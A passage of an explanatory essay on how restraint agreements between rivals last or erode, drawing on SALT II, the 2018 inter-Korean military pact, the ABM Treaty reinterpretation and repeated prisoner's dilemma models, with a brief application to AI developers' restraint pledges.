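# How restraint agreements between rivals last or erode, and what this means for AI developers

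## What a restraint agreement is, and the ways one can end

Rivals sometimes agree to limit what they build, test or deploy, even though no higher authority can enforce the agreement. Most of the well-documented examples are arms control agreements between states. Some of those ended with a formal notice or an open breach, while others stopped restraining anyone even though they were still officially in force.

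The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, in June 1979 to cap their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and within five years they were accusing each other of violating it. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never entered into force. Both governments pledged to keep to its terms anyway, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress of "violations and probable violations" of Soviet arms control commitments (Reagan Library, 1984). The Soviet government responded with its own list of accusations. Both lists included SALT II, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). In one dispute, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to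 Wreck Arms Accords* (June 1985), the United States said the Soviets had tested a second new type of missile, the SS-25, when the treaty allowed only one. The Soviets replied that it was the old SS-13, modernised as the treaty permitted. Both governments still said they were keeping to the limits.

### Three forms of restraint

A restraint agreement is an understanding, written or not, in which each rival limits its own conduct on condition that the others do too. A country that scraps old bombers because they are expensive to fly has not made such an agreement, since its decision doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

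The idea that enemies can usefully cooperate over weapons owes a great deal to the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls this the most generally accepted definition. It covers more than restraint agreements, because it includes measures against accidental war that may not limit any weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that the common interest of two enemies does not depend on trust, and that pretending to trust each other may make it harder for them to reach a real understanding.

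Restraint agreements can be formal, tacit or unilateral. Schelling and Halperin counted the last two as arms control too, a point the historian Michael Krepon stresses in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019).

A treaty binds its parties under international law, usually after each has ratified it, and the law of treaties governs how they may leave. Vaynman counts about 225 written arms control agreements since 1713, including some that are not treaties. That is only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

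A political pledge is a public promise without legal force. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons, and Russia confirmed the Soviet promise in January 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, credits the initiatives with the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest nuclear reductions to date, but also says that the pledges are not verifiable and that compliance is hard to establish. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, say that the pledges traded durability for speed. Moscow had proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty, but Washington was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says of unilateral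 initiatives generally that governments can start them quickly and adjust them easily, but that they typically lack cooperative monitoring.

The third form, parallel restraint, involves no agreement. Each side holds back for as long as it sees the other doing the same. Schelling's example was the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. He called it a genuine instance of arms control, even though nobody had negotiated its details or signed anything, because each side would probably resume testing if the other did. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States free to test after 31 December 1959 and promised only to announce any resumption beforehand. The pause still lasted until August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It carried out 31 tests in three months, according to the JFK Library's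 *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Schelling thought that unwritten limits have to be crude. If neither side can explain itself in detail, each must be able to recognise the same line on its own, such as "no tests". A pause that covered only certain explosive yields or altitudes would leave each side guessing what the other thought was covered, and ambiguous conduct would erode it much sooner. A written text allows finer distinctions, but it also lets the parties agree on words while disagreeing about the reasons for them, which causes trouble later.

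The forms are not fixed for life. Washington and Moscow signed SALT II as a treaty and then observed it as a political pledge.

### The working parts

SALT II had most of the parts that a written agreement needs. It limited missile launchers and bombers, with a ceiling of 2,400 for each side in the 1974 framework, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. Its definitions set out which objects fell under the ceiling, including what made a missile a "new type". Such definitions become outdated when technology changes quickly. Schelling warned that a satellite that reassures both sides one year may look like a targeting aid the next.

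A counting rule specifies how objects count toward a limit. SALT II had a second ceiling of 1,320, which, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy*, covered missiles with multiple warheads and bombers that carried cruise missiles. Each missile or bomber counted as one, however many weapons it carried. In 1985 Reagan decided to retire a Poseidon missile submarine when a new Trident joined the fleet, to stay within the treaty's missile limits.

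Verification is how each party checks that the other is complying. Under SALT II, each side relied on "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites. Other agreements use self-reporting or inspectors on the ground. Vaynman explains that governments do not always choose the most thorough method because intrusive inspections cost money and reveal a state's weaknesses to a potential enemy, even though they are more likely to catch cheating and catch it sooner. A state can end up worse off than with no agreement if there is too little monitoring to detect cheating or so much that it exposes the state's weaknesses.

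A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties raise and settle compliance questions, usually in private. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 and were still using it regularly in 1984, even as they publicly accused each other of violations. North and South Korea promised to set up a similar body, a joint military committee, in their September 2018 military agreement. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *South Korea presses North on military pact* reported that South Korea was still asking for the committee in August 2021.

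The last two parts are the agreement's duration and its withdrawal clause. SALT II was to last until the end of 1985. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully, usually after giving notice, and some clauses also require the party to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how such clauses work. If a treaty has neither an end date nor a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

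### Six endings

Finke distinguishes agreements that have achieved their purpose from those that a party wants to leave even though they have not. Historical cases require more than these two categories.

- Fulfilment: in 2013 Russia shipped the last reactor fuel under a 1993 deal to convert 500 tonnes of its weapons uranium for American power stations.
- Expiry: the first SALT agreement on offensive missiles ran out in 1977, though Washington was still observing it in the 1980s on condition that Moscow did.
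- Replacement: START I superseded SALT II in 1991.
- Lawful withdrawal: the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice.
- Open violation: in March 1935 Germany announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade.
- Erosion: the Korean agreement of 2018 lost most of its restraining effect before either side renounced it.

Fulfilment is the rarest of these endings, at least for agreements that set limits. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole treaty. A promise not to do something has no natural end point, unlike the uranium deal, which could be completed because it set a quantity.

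A single agreement can also end in several ways. SALT II would have expired in December 1985, Reagan abandoned it as a standard for American forces in May 1986, and its formal successor came five years later.

Erosion is the loss of an agreement's restraining effect while it formally remains in force, and it is the hardest ending to put a date on. The Korean agreement set up no-fly zones along the border, limited live-fire exercises and removed guard posts. On 14 October 2022 the North fired about 560 artillery rounds into the buffer zone at sea. Seoul's Joint Chiefs of Staff called this a clear violation. The North's General Staff said it was responding to some ten hours of South Korean artillery fire near the front the day before. The Diplomat's *Following Spate of Artillery Fire, North Korea Warns of the South’s Military* (2022) reported both statements and the South's tally of at least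 four violations since 2018. The Diplomat's *What Was in the Now Scrapped Inter Korea Military Agreement* (2023) put the total at 17 by the end of 2022.

The agreement formally broke down in November 2023, after the North launched a military satellite. The launch broke United Nations resolutions but, in The Diplomat's reading, no term of the agreement. Seoul suspended the no-fly zone in response, and later the same day the North declared that it would never again be bound by any part of the agreement (Davenport, *North Korea Ends Inter-Korean Military Agreement*, 2024). Its defence ministry said that the deal had long been "a mere scrap of paper" (Manila Bulletin, *N Korea suspends military accord with South after satellite launch*, 2023). Critics in Seoul had also been saying that it existed in name only.

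If both sides thought so little of the agreement, why had neither ended it earlier? Some experts cited by The Diplomat suspected that the North wanted Seoul to announce the end and take the blame. That seems plausible, and the same motive would give any party a reason to leave an agreement formally in force after it had stopped valuing it. The agreement may still have had some value, though. 38 North's *The Failure of the 9/19 Comprehensive Military Agreement* (2024) considers many of its provisions redundant but credits it with helping to regulate the North's conduct. In February 2026 the South Korean government said it would seek to restore the no-fly zone, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *South to seek to reinstate 2018 inter-Korean military pact* (2026).

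### Reinterpretation, circumvention and violation

Suppose two navies agree to own no more than ten large ships each, and define a large ship as one over 150 metres long. The first navy already has ten and wants another. Its lawyers decide that "long" refers to length at the waterline, so a new ship that measures 158 metres from bow to stern but 147 at the waterline does not count. This is reinterpretation, in which a party adopts a new reading of unchanged terms. The second navy leaves the definition alone and builds fifteen 149-metre ships, each with the guns of a much bigger ship. This is circumvention, in which a party complies with the terms as written but defeats their purpose. If the first navy then builds a 200-metre ship, it commits a violation, because no reasonable reading of the terms allows that ship.

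In practice, the two navies would not agree on these labels. The 158-metre ship is disputed conduct because one navy's reading of the agreement allows it and the other's forbids it. The second navy will probably call it a violation and may build a similar ship in response. The SS-25 dispute was similar, but it was over the meaning of "new type" rather than "long".

Circumvention is a separate difficulty because judging whether conduct defeats an agreement's purpose requires knowing what that purpose was. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims that governments bring to negotiations: disarmament, stability (limits on weapons that reward striking first) and advantage over the rival. It argues from history that successful agreements have served several of these aims at once. Perhaps the first navy signed to keep heavy guns out of nearby waters, and the second to save money on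 big hulls. The fifteen short ships would then defeat the first navy's purpose but be consistent with the second's. The two navies might never have signed if they had insisted on agreeing on a purpose first.

### Why two parties are a special case

When an agreement has many parties, other members can respond to such a dispute by saying which reading they share and rejecting a self-serving one. Finke notes, for example, that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

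When an agreement has only two parties, no majority can settle a dispute, and there is often no outside judge. As of February 1984, no one had taken the alleged breaches of SALT II to the United Nations. In Korea, the United Nations Command supervises military confrontations between the two sides, but the 2018 agreement gave it no role, and 38 North points out that this left it unclear who had jurisdiction over a breach. Without an outside judge, each party judges its own compliance. The Soviet government complained in 1985 that Washington wanted to determine "as it thinks fit which obligations will be observed". Moscow did something similar when it ruled that its own missile was an old one.

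The remedies are also blunt. A party that feels cheated can protest or copy the conduct, but if it leaves, only the other party is still bound by the limits. In November 2023, Seoul tried the milder step of suspending one clause, and the North renounced the whole agreement the same day. Seoul did not formally suspend the rest until June 2024, after the North tested missiles and sent over balloons full of trash (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

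These problems now matter for AI companies, because in the second half of 2026 rival developers of the most capable models publicly pledged restraint. Finke assumes that even if states signed a treaty capping the computing power used to train AI, their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Companies that have only made pledges may have even less reason to keep to a shared interpretation of the terms.

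## Why rivals comply without an enforcer, and what disputed terms do to compliance

One reason to keep an agreement that nobody enforces is to maintain a good reputation. Another is that if one party stops complying, its rival can stop too. Game theorists study the second reason with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two parties repeatedly choose whether to comply or cheat, each without seeing the other's current choice.

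In any one period, a party can end up in one of four positions. From best to worst, it cheats while the other complies (T), both comply (C), both race (R), or it complies while the other cheats (S). Many textbooks instead label mutual compliance R and mutual racing P. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in the computer tournaments that made the model famous (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). If the parties meet only once, each does better by cheating, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they complied.

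### When compliance pays

Repeated dealings give rivals a reason to comply, because a party that cheats today can lose the benefits of the agreement tomorrow. Let δ (delta) be the weight a party gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now. δ is lower when a party is impatient or unsure that there will be a next period.

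Suppose that any breach ends the agreement for good and both sides race from then on. A party that always complies gets C in every period, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1−δ).

A party that cheats gets T once and R in every later period, which is worth

T + δR/(1−δ).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives C ≥ T(1−δ) + δR, and rearranging gives

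δ ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

With the usual values, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A party that gives the next period at least half the weight of this one therefore has no reason to cheat if it expects the other to comply. But if each side expects the other to race, racing is the best reply at any δ, so the condition shows only that mutual compliance can sustain itself.

A "period" here is the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose a party values each year nine-tenths as much as the year before and can hide a breach for n years. The condition becomes 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.5, which holds for six years (0.53) but not for seven (0.48), so slow detection can undo an agreement even between fairly patient parties. A larger gain from cheating also makes compliance harder to sustain. If cheating while the other complies were worth 21 rather than 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

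### Honest conduct that looks like a breach

The derivation assumes that both sides agree on what a breach is. In the dispute over the Soviet SS-25 missile, they did not.

Let q be the probability, in any period, that one side reads the other's honest conduct as a breach. Even if both comply, the agreement now survives each period only with probability 1−q. It is easiest to measure each option by what it adds to permanent racing. Compliance adds C−R now and again in each later period that the agreement reaches, for a total of (C−R)/(1−δ(1−q)). Cheating adds T−R once. Compliance pays when the first is at least as large as the second, which works out to

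δ(1−q) ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

Suppose each side independently misreads the other in 5% of periods. The chance that both read correctly is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so q is 0.0975. The threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. Even if neither side cheats, the agreement lasts an average of 1/0.0975, or about ten, periods and will more likely than not end within seven.

The threshold changes so little that, for a party with a δ of 0.9, the misreading rate q would have to exceed 0.44 before cheating became attractive. Misreadings at that rate would end most agreements within two periods. In this model, then, disputed terms do harm mainly by ending agreements that both sides still want to keep, and much less by tempting either side to break them.

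Nobody seems to know whether a 5% error rate is realistic. Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* that researchers have never measured how often partners misperceive each other outside the laboratory. Experiments on the repeated dilemma have used error rates of 12.5 to 15%, so 5% is not an extreme assumption.

### Punishing and forgiving

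An obvious remedy is to overlook some suspected breaches. Suppose each side punishes only a fraction p of them, chosen at random, by ending the agreement. Misreadings then end the agreement less often, but a real breach is also more likely to go unpunished. With the same payoffs, and if the rival always notices a real breach, compliance still pays as long as

p ≥ (1−δ)/(δ(1−2q)).

Patient parties can overlook far more suspected breaches than impatient ones. At a δ of 0.9 and a q of 0.0975, p can be as low as 0.14, so the parties can overlook six suspected breaches in seven, and the agreement lasts about 72 periods on average instead of ten. At a δ of 0.6, they can overlook only about one in six, and the agreement lasts about 12 periods.

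Real governments would find this harder than the arithmetic suggests. They overlook violations that look minor instead of forgiving at random, so a rival that learns where they draw the line can encroach a little at a time just below it. Responding strictly to every small encroachment prevents this, but then any misreading could make the agreement collapse. The payoff S, which a party gets when it complies while the other cheats, also matters, though the formulas above leave it out. A party can let a doubtful case go if S is a modest loss for one period, but may not dare to if it could mean losing a war.

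Reruns of Axelrod's second tournament show how much a small rate of error can hurt a strict strategy. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both of Axelrod's original tournaments. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code for the 63 entries to the second one working again and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. When they flipped 1% of moves at random, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. It did worse because two tit-for-tat players cannot easily recover from a mistake. One accidental defection provokes a retaliation, which provokes another, and the players keep taking turns punishing each other. An entry by Otto Borufsen, with extra rules for escaping such cycles, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

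The agreement in the derivation above is even less forgiving, because any breach ends it for good. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) notes that an opponent's errors will inevitably push Grim into permanent defection.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three responses to such errors. Generous tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished. Contrite tit-for-tat does not retaliate when punished for its own accidental defection. Pavlov, which switches its choice whenever its last payoff was low, was not robust. Generous tit-for-tat did well against players who had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

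Contrition is probably the least useful of these ideas for a restraint agreement, though, because Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice. A government whose gun crew fires by accident knows what happened and can accept the response, but one that thinks its missile is legal has nothing to be contrite about. Boyd and Mathew treat this as a separate, harder problem because the two partners believe different things about what took place. Apologies have the same problem. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found that costly apologies can keep agreements going in a model with frequent mistakes, but apologising for disputed conduct would usually mean conceding the rival's reading of the terms.

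Boyd and Mathew's own solution is an arbitrator. In their model, a player who sees a defection asks a third party whether it really happened. If it did, the arbitrator says so, and the defector falls into bad standing and must cooperate through one round of punishment. If the arbitrator says it didn't, the accuser falls into bad standing instead. Both players act on the ruling even if one of them privately disagrees, so cooperation resumes. When the benefit of cooperation is three times what the cooperator gives up, an arbitrator who is right roughly 75 to 80% of the time is accurate enough in the cases they studied, although random rulings would not work. Experiments also support arbitration. In *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common* (2024), Lenfesty and colleagues found that the players who earned most both used arbitration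 and forgave, but rival powers often have no arbitrator to turn to.

People adapt when they know that errors happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In most sessions the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and told only the player who had made it. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players still cooperated in 63 to 77% of the rounds just after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42% in games without errors. Many waited for a second defection before punishing. This leniency was profitable, but while players seem to have coped with occasional errors, they struggled when errors were frequent. In the sessions with the highest payoff for cooperation, overall cooperation was 78% without errors, 82% when one move in sixteen was reversed, and 59% when one in eight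 was.

The players did not know what their partners had intended. In a companion experiment, reported in *It's the Thought That Counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber let players see what their partners had meant to do, and cooperation returned to about the level of games without errors. Diplomats can explain their governments' intentions, but a government that means to cheat will give the same explanation as an honest one.

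### Price wars in which nobody cheated

Punishment doesn't have to be permanent. The best-known analysis of temporary punishment comes from economists who study cartels, groups of firms that agree to hold back output and keep prices high. Their deal is a restraint agreement, and the firms usually have to police it themselves.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which can fall either because a member overproduces or because customers buy less. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods, and then go back to restricting output.

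In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that the others haven't, so they all know that a low price means weak demand. They still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and someone would do it. The price wars therefore help hold the cartel together, though an outsider might take them for its collapse. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of dropping below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, which produces about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Green and Porter think the model fits that industry well, though they concede that its assumptions are restrictive.

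The same idea can recover much of the value lost in the earlier example. With a δ of 0.9 and a 5% misreading rate on each side, suspending the agreement for two periods after each suspected breach is enough to deter cheating. The parties then keep about 86% of the gain over permanent racing that the agreement would bring without misreadings. If the first misreading ends the agreement for good, they keep about 53%.

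Rivals in arms may not do as well as the railways, for two reasons. A firm can end a price cut by raising its price again, but a missile built during a suspension is still there afterwards, and so is what engineers learned from a test. The firms also all observe the same price, so they agree on when a price war starts and ends. Parties that read a treaty differently may disagree about whether a suspension is justified, and the accused side may treat it as a new breach. Something much like this happened when the Korean agreement ended in 2023.

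### Why honest readings diverge

So far q has been a fixed probability, which treats misreadings as accidents. But experiments on bargaining suggest that people tend to choose the reading that favours them and sincerely believe it is the fair or correct one.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the most useful of these experiments. Pairs of students negotiated as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same case file. They had half an hour to settle, paying legal costs as time went by, and if they failed, a real judge's decision on the case set the award. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy.

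The researchers varied only when the students learned their roles. Of the pairs who learned them before reading the file, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who read the file first. Both groups had the same facts and incentives, so the difference must come from how people read when they already know their side. They notice and remember the evidence that helps them, then overestimate how strongly a neutral judge would agree.

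*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this and related work, including a way to reduce the bias. When experimenters had students list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In wage talks between Pennsylvania school boards and teachers' unions, which the review also covers, each side tended to pick comparison districts that supported its own position, and strikes were more common where the two sides' lists of districts differed more. An earlier laboratory study, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), found a similar bias among people bargaining under the threat of a costly strike.

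Governments arguing over missiles differ from students arguing over a traffic accident. Governments have lawyers whose job includes anticipating the other side's case, which might reduce the bias. But those lawyers work for officials who want a particular weapon and care much more about the outcome than a student cares about a few dollars. The bias seems unlikely to disappear. In real disputes it is also hard to tell the bias from tactics, because a government that knows its reading of an agreement is weak will defend it just as firmly.

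If the bias does carry over, the earlier calculation is too optimistic. The 5% figures assumed that errors occur independently in each period, but a self-serving reading persists from one period to the next, and it is most likely to appear when a party wants something that the terms might forbid. The result on timing also suggests that the parties would do better to settle the meaning of a term before either has a weapons programme that depends on it.

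The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore describe a related problem in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). In their theory, each party feels entitled to the best outcome that the contract allows. Suppose a buyer and a seller leave the price open between 10 and 20. At 14, the buyer feels overcharged by 4 and the seller underpaid by 6, and the two grievances add up to 10 at any price in the range. A party that feels short-changed then does only what the contract literally requires, which no court could punish. Hart and Moore call this shading. A fixed price causes less resentment but cannot adapt when circumstances change.

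Hart and Moore had commercial contracts in mind, and they assume the psychology rather than prove it. Still, a government that feels cheated under a restraint agreement might shade by answering questions late, giving the shortest permitted notice of an exercise, or no longer volunteering data that it never had to share. None of this would violate the agreement, but it would leave the rival less informed and more suspicious, making another misreading more likely.

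### How much monitoring a rival can accept

Inspections could reduce rivals' damaging uncertainty about each other's conduct, but they can also expose a state's weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. Without inspections, a deal is possible when

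δ[λ + τ(1−λ)] × surplus ≥ δλ × gain − k,

where "surplus" is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and "gain" is how much better off the arming state would be once armed than if the other side caught and punished it. The left side is the most that the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it. The right side is the temptation.

If τ is too low for this, the state can raise it by letting inspectors in. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or to build its own forces more effectively. If even the least monitoring needed to deter cheating reveals too much, no deal is possible.

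Without that danger, according to the model, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough inspection, a state would gain no more by cheating on a deal than by arming openly without one. The result is surprising because people usually blame temptation and distrust when arms control fails. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

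They test the theory on three periods of history. One is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. It most closely guarded Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was cheating by hiding weapons, and their mistake contributed to a war.

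Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, in yards that spies and journalists could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Civil aircraft and their factories could switch quickly to military use, which only inspectors could have tracked. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the 1980s, Washington and Moscow agreed to inspections of missile sites only after American officials replaced their demand for access "anytime, anywhere" with a narrower scheme that protected other secrets.

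Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings made up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the figure doesn't show that the monitoring problem caused that arming, and three settings are too few to establish how often the problem is decisive. The Iraqi case is also disputed. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, did settle the question. But it did so under military occupation, and no government would agree to that much access in advance.

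The model also assumes that the monitoring state may miss cheating but never mistakes honest conduct for cheating, which rules out the disputes that most of this section is about. In practice, more access could settle disputes or start them. Inspectors can clear up a suspicion, as they might have done in Iraq, or they can find dual-use equipment that nobody would otherwise have argued about. Monitoring reveals what a party has done, but a clearer view of the disputed missile won't settle a quarrel over whether the terms allow it.

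### What a good compliance record proves

Governments mostly keep their treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to comply with what they sign, and that deliberate cheating explains few of the failures. More often, they argued, the language is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or administrative capacity to do what it promised, or the changes take longer than the treaty assumed. If that is right, threats of punishment are mostly irrelevant, and the parties instead need better information, help for those who are struggling, and a forum for resolving disputes over what the terms mean.

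George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may choose to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. If so, high compliance with hardly any punishment is to be expected, and it does not show how a more demanding treaty would fare. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

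The condition for compliance shows how this can work. In a shallow agreement, racing might be worth 1 to each side, mutual compliance 1.2 and cheating alone 1.3. The threshold for δ is then 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, so even fairly impatient parties will comply. In a deep agreement, racing might still be worth 1, but mutual compliance 4 and cheating alone 13, which raises the threshold to 9/12, or 0.75. Parties with a δ of 0.6 would keep the first agreement perfectly and break the second, and a record drawn only from agreements like the first would make them look very reliable.

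Downs and his colleagues seem to be right that a compliance rate alone can't show whether an agreement restrained anyone. That requires estimating what the parties would have done without it, which is difficult and often guesswork. Occasionally there is direct evidence, such as the submarine that Reagan retired to comply with SALT II. But their argument does not refute the Chayeses' account of why breaches happen, because an agreement can be deep and still fail when its terms are unclear. Harsher punishment discourages deliberate cheating, but when the parties read the same words differently, it mainly makes the consequences of each misreading worse.

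## One party rereads the text: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In October 1985 the United States government announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which it had kept for thirteen years, allowed much more than the government had previously said. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the treaty in May 1972 to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The disputed wording had not changed since then, but President Reagan now had a weapons programme that it seemed to forbid.

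Limiting missile defences could make both superpowers safer, because each deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A defence that could stop retaliation would remove that deterrent, and the other side would probably build more missiles to get through it. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, describes the treaty as a way of keeping both countries vulnerable so that neither would dare to strike first.

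### The provisions at issue

The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol cut the limit to one site each. Neither side could defend its whole territory. The text, reproduced in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, set no expiry date, but a party could leave at six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

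The argument of 1985 was about two articles and a supplementary statement:

- Article II defined an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- In Article V, each side promised not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
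- Agreed Statement D dealt with future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created one that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits on it and agree them by amendment.

The heads of the two delegations initialled Statement D on the day of the signing, along with six others collected in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). The opening words of Statement D tie it to Article III, which listed the few fixed sites where each side could deploy a defence.

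In March 1983 Reagan proposed a missile defence for the whole country. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers, particle beams and small rockets that would orbit the earth and ram missiles in flight. The treaty plainly banned deploying such a defence. It also banned testing a laser in orbit if the laser counted as an ABM "system" or "component" under Article II.

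### Three readings

Abraham Sofaer, a former judge and the State Department's legal adviser, set out three readings of the treaty in a study that Reagan sent to Congress in 1987. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* summarises them. On the narrow reading, the ban on space-based and mobile systems covered every technology, old or new. On the broad reading, a party could develop and test systems based on new physical principles anywhere, but could not deploy them. A third, even broader reading also allowed deployment. A Defense Department lawyer had argued for this third reading before Sofaer began his review, but Sofaer rejected it and chose the broad reading.

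The choice mattered most for tests in space. *Weighing the Evidence* (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reviewed the SDI projects one by one. Under the narrow reading, engineers could do laboratory research, test complete devices at fixed sites on land, and fly parts too weak to serve as real components. A sensor in space could observe objects in orbit, for example, but could not guide an attack on a missile. Under the broad reading, the sensor could track a missile just after launch, and a laser in space could fire at full power. The broadest reading would have added little in the short run because nobody had a laser weapon to deploy.

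Holmes and Weinrod also gave the fullest textual case for the broad reading. They argued that if Article II already covered lasers, the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about them, because Article III already banned deployment of anything it did not list. They also pointed out that the drafters explicitly banned testing in Article V but left the word out of Statement D. Finally, the drafters assumed in Statement D that somebody might "create" a new system. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty and was now Reagan's special adviser on arms control, wrote in a 1985 memorandum that both governments took "create" to include development and testing.

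The case for the narrow reading starts from the word "currently", which would be unnecessary if the list of components were complete rather than a set of examples. Statement D also calls the new devices "ABM systems" and "components", the terms Article V uses for what neither side may test in space. Statement D still has a function under the narrow reading. The treaty let each side develop and test new devices at fixed sites on land, and Statement D made clear that neither side could deploy them without a further agreement.

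Irish, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wrote in *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (1986) that he thought neither camp had shown that the text was clear. The drafters could have settled the matter, he noted, by defining an ABM system as "any current system", or by adding that the definition also covered new technologies. He thought an unbiased reader of the main text would probably choose the narrow reading, because a treaty of unlimited duration could hardly end an arms race if it ignored new weapons.

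### What the rules of interpretation favour

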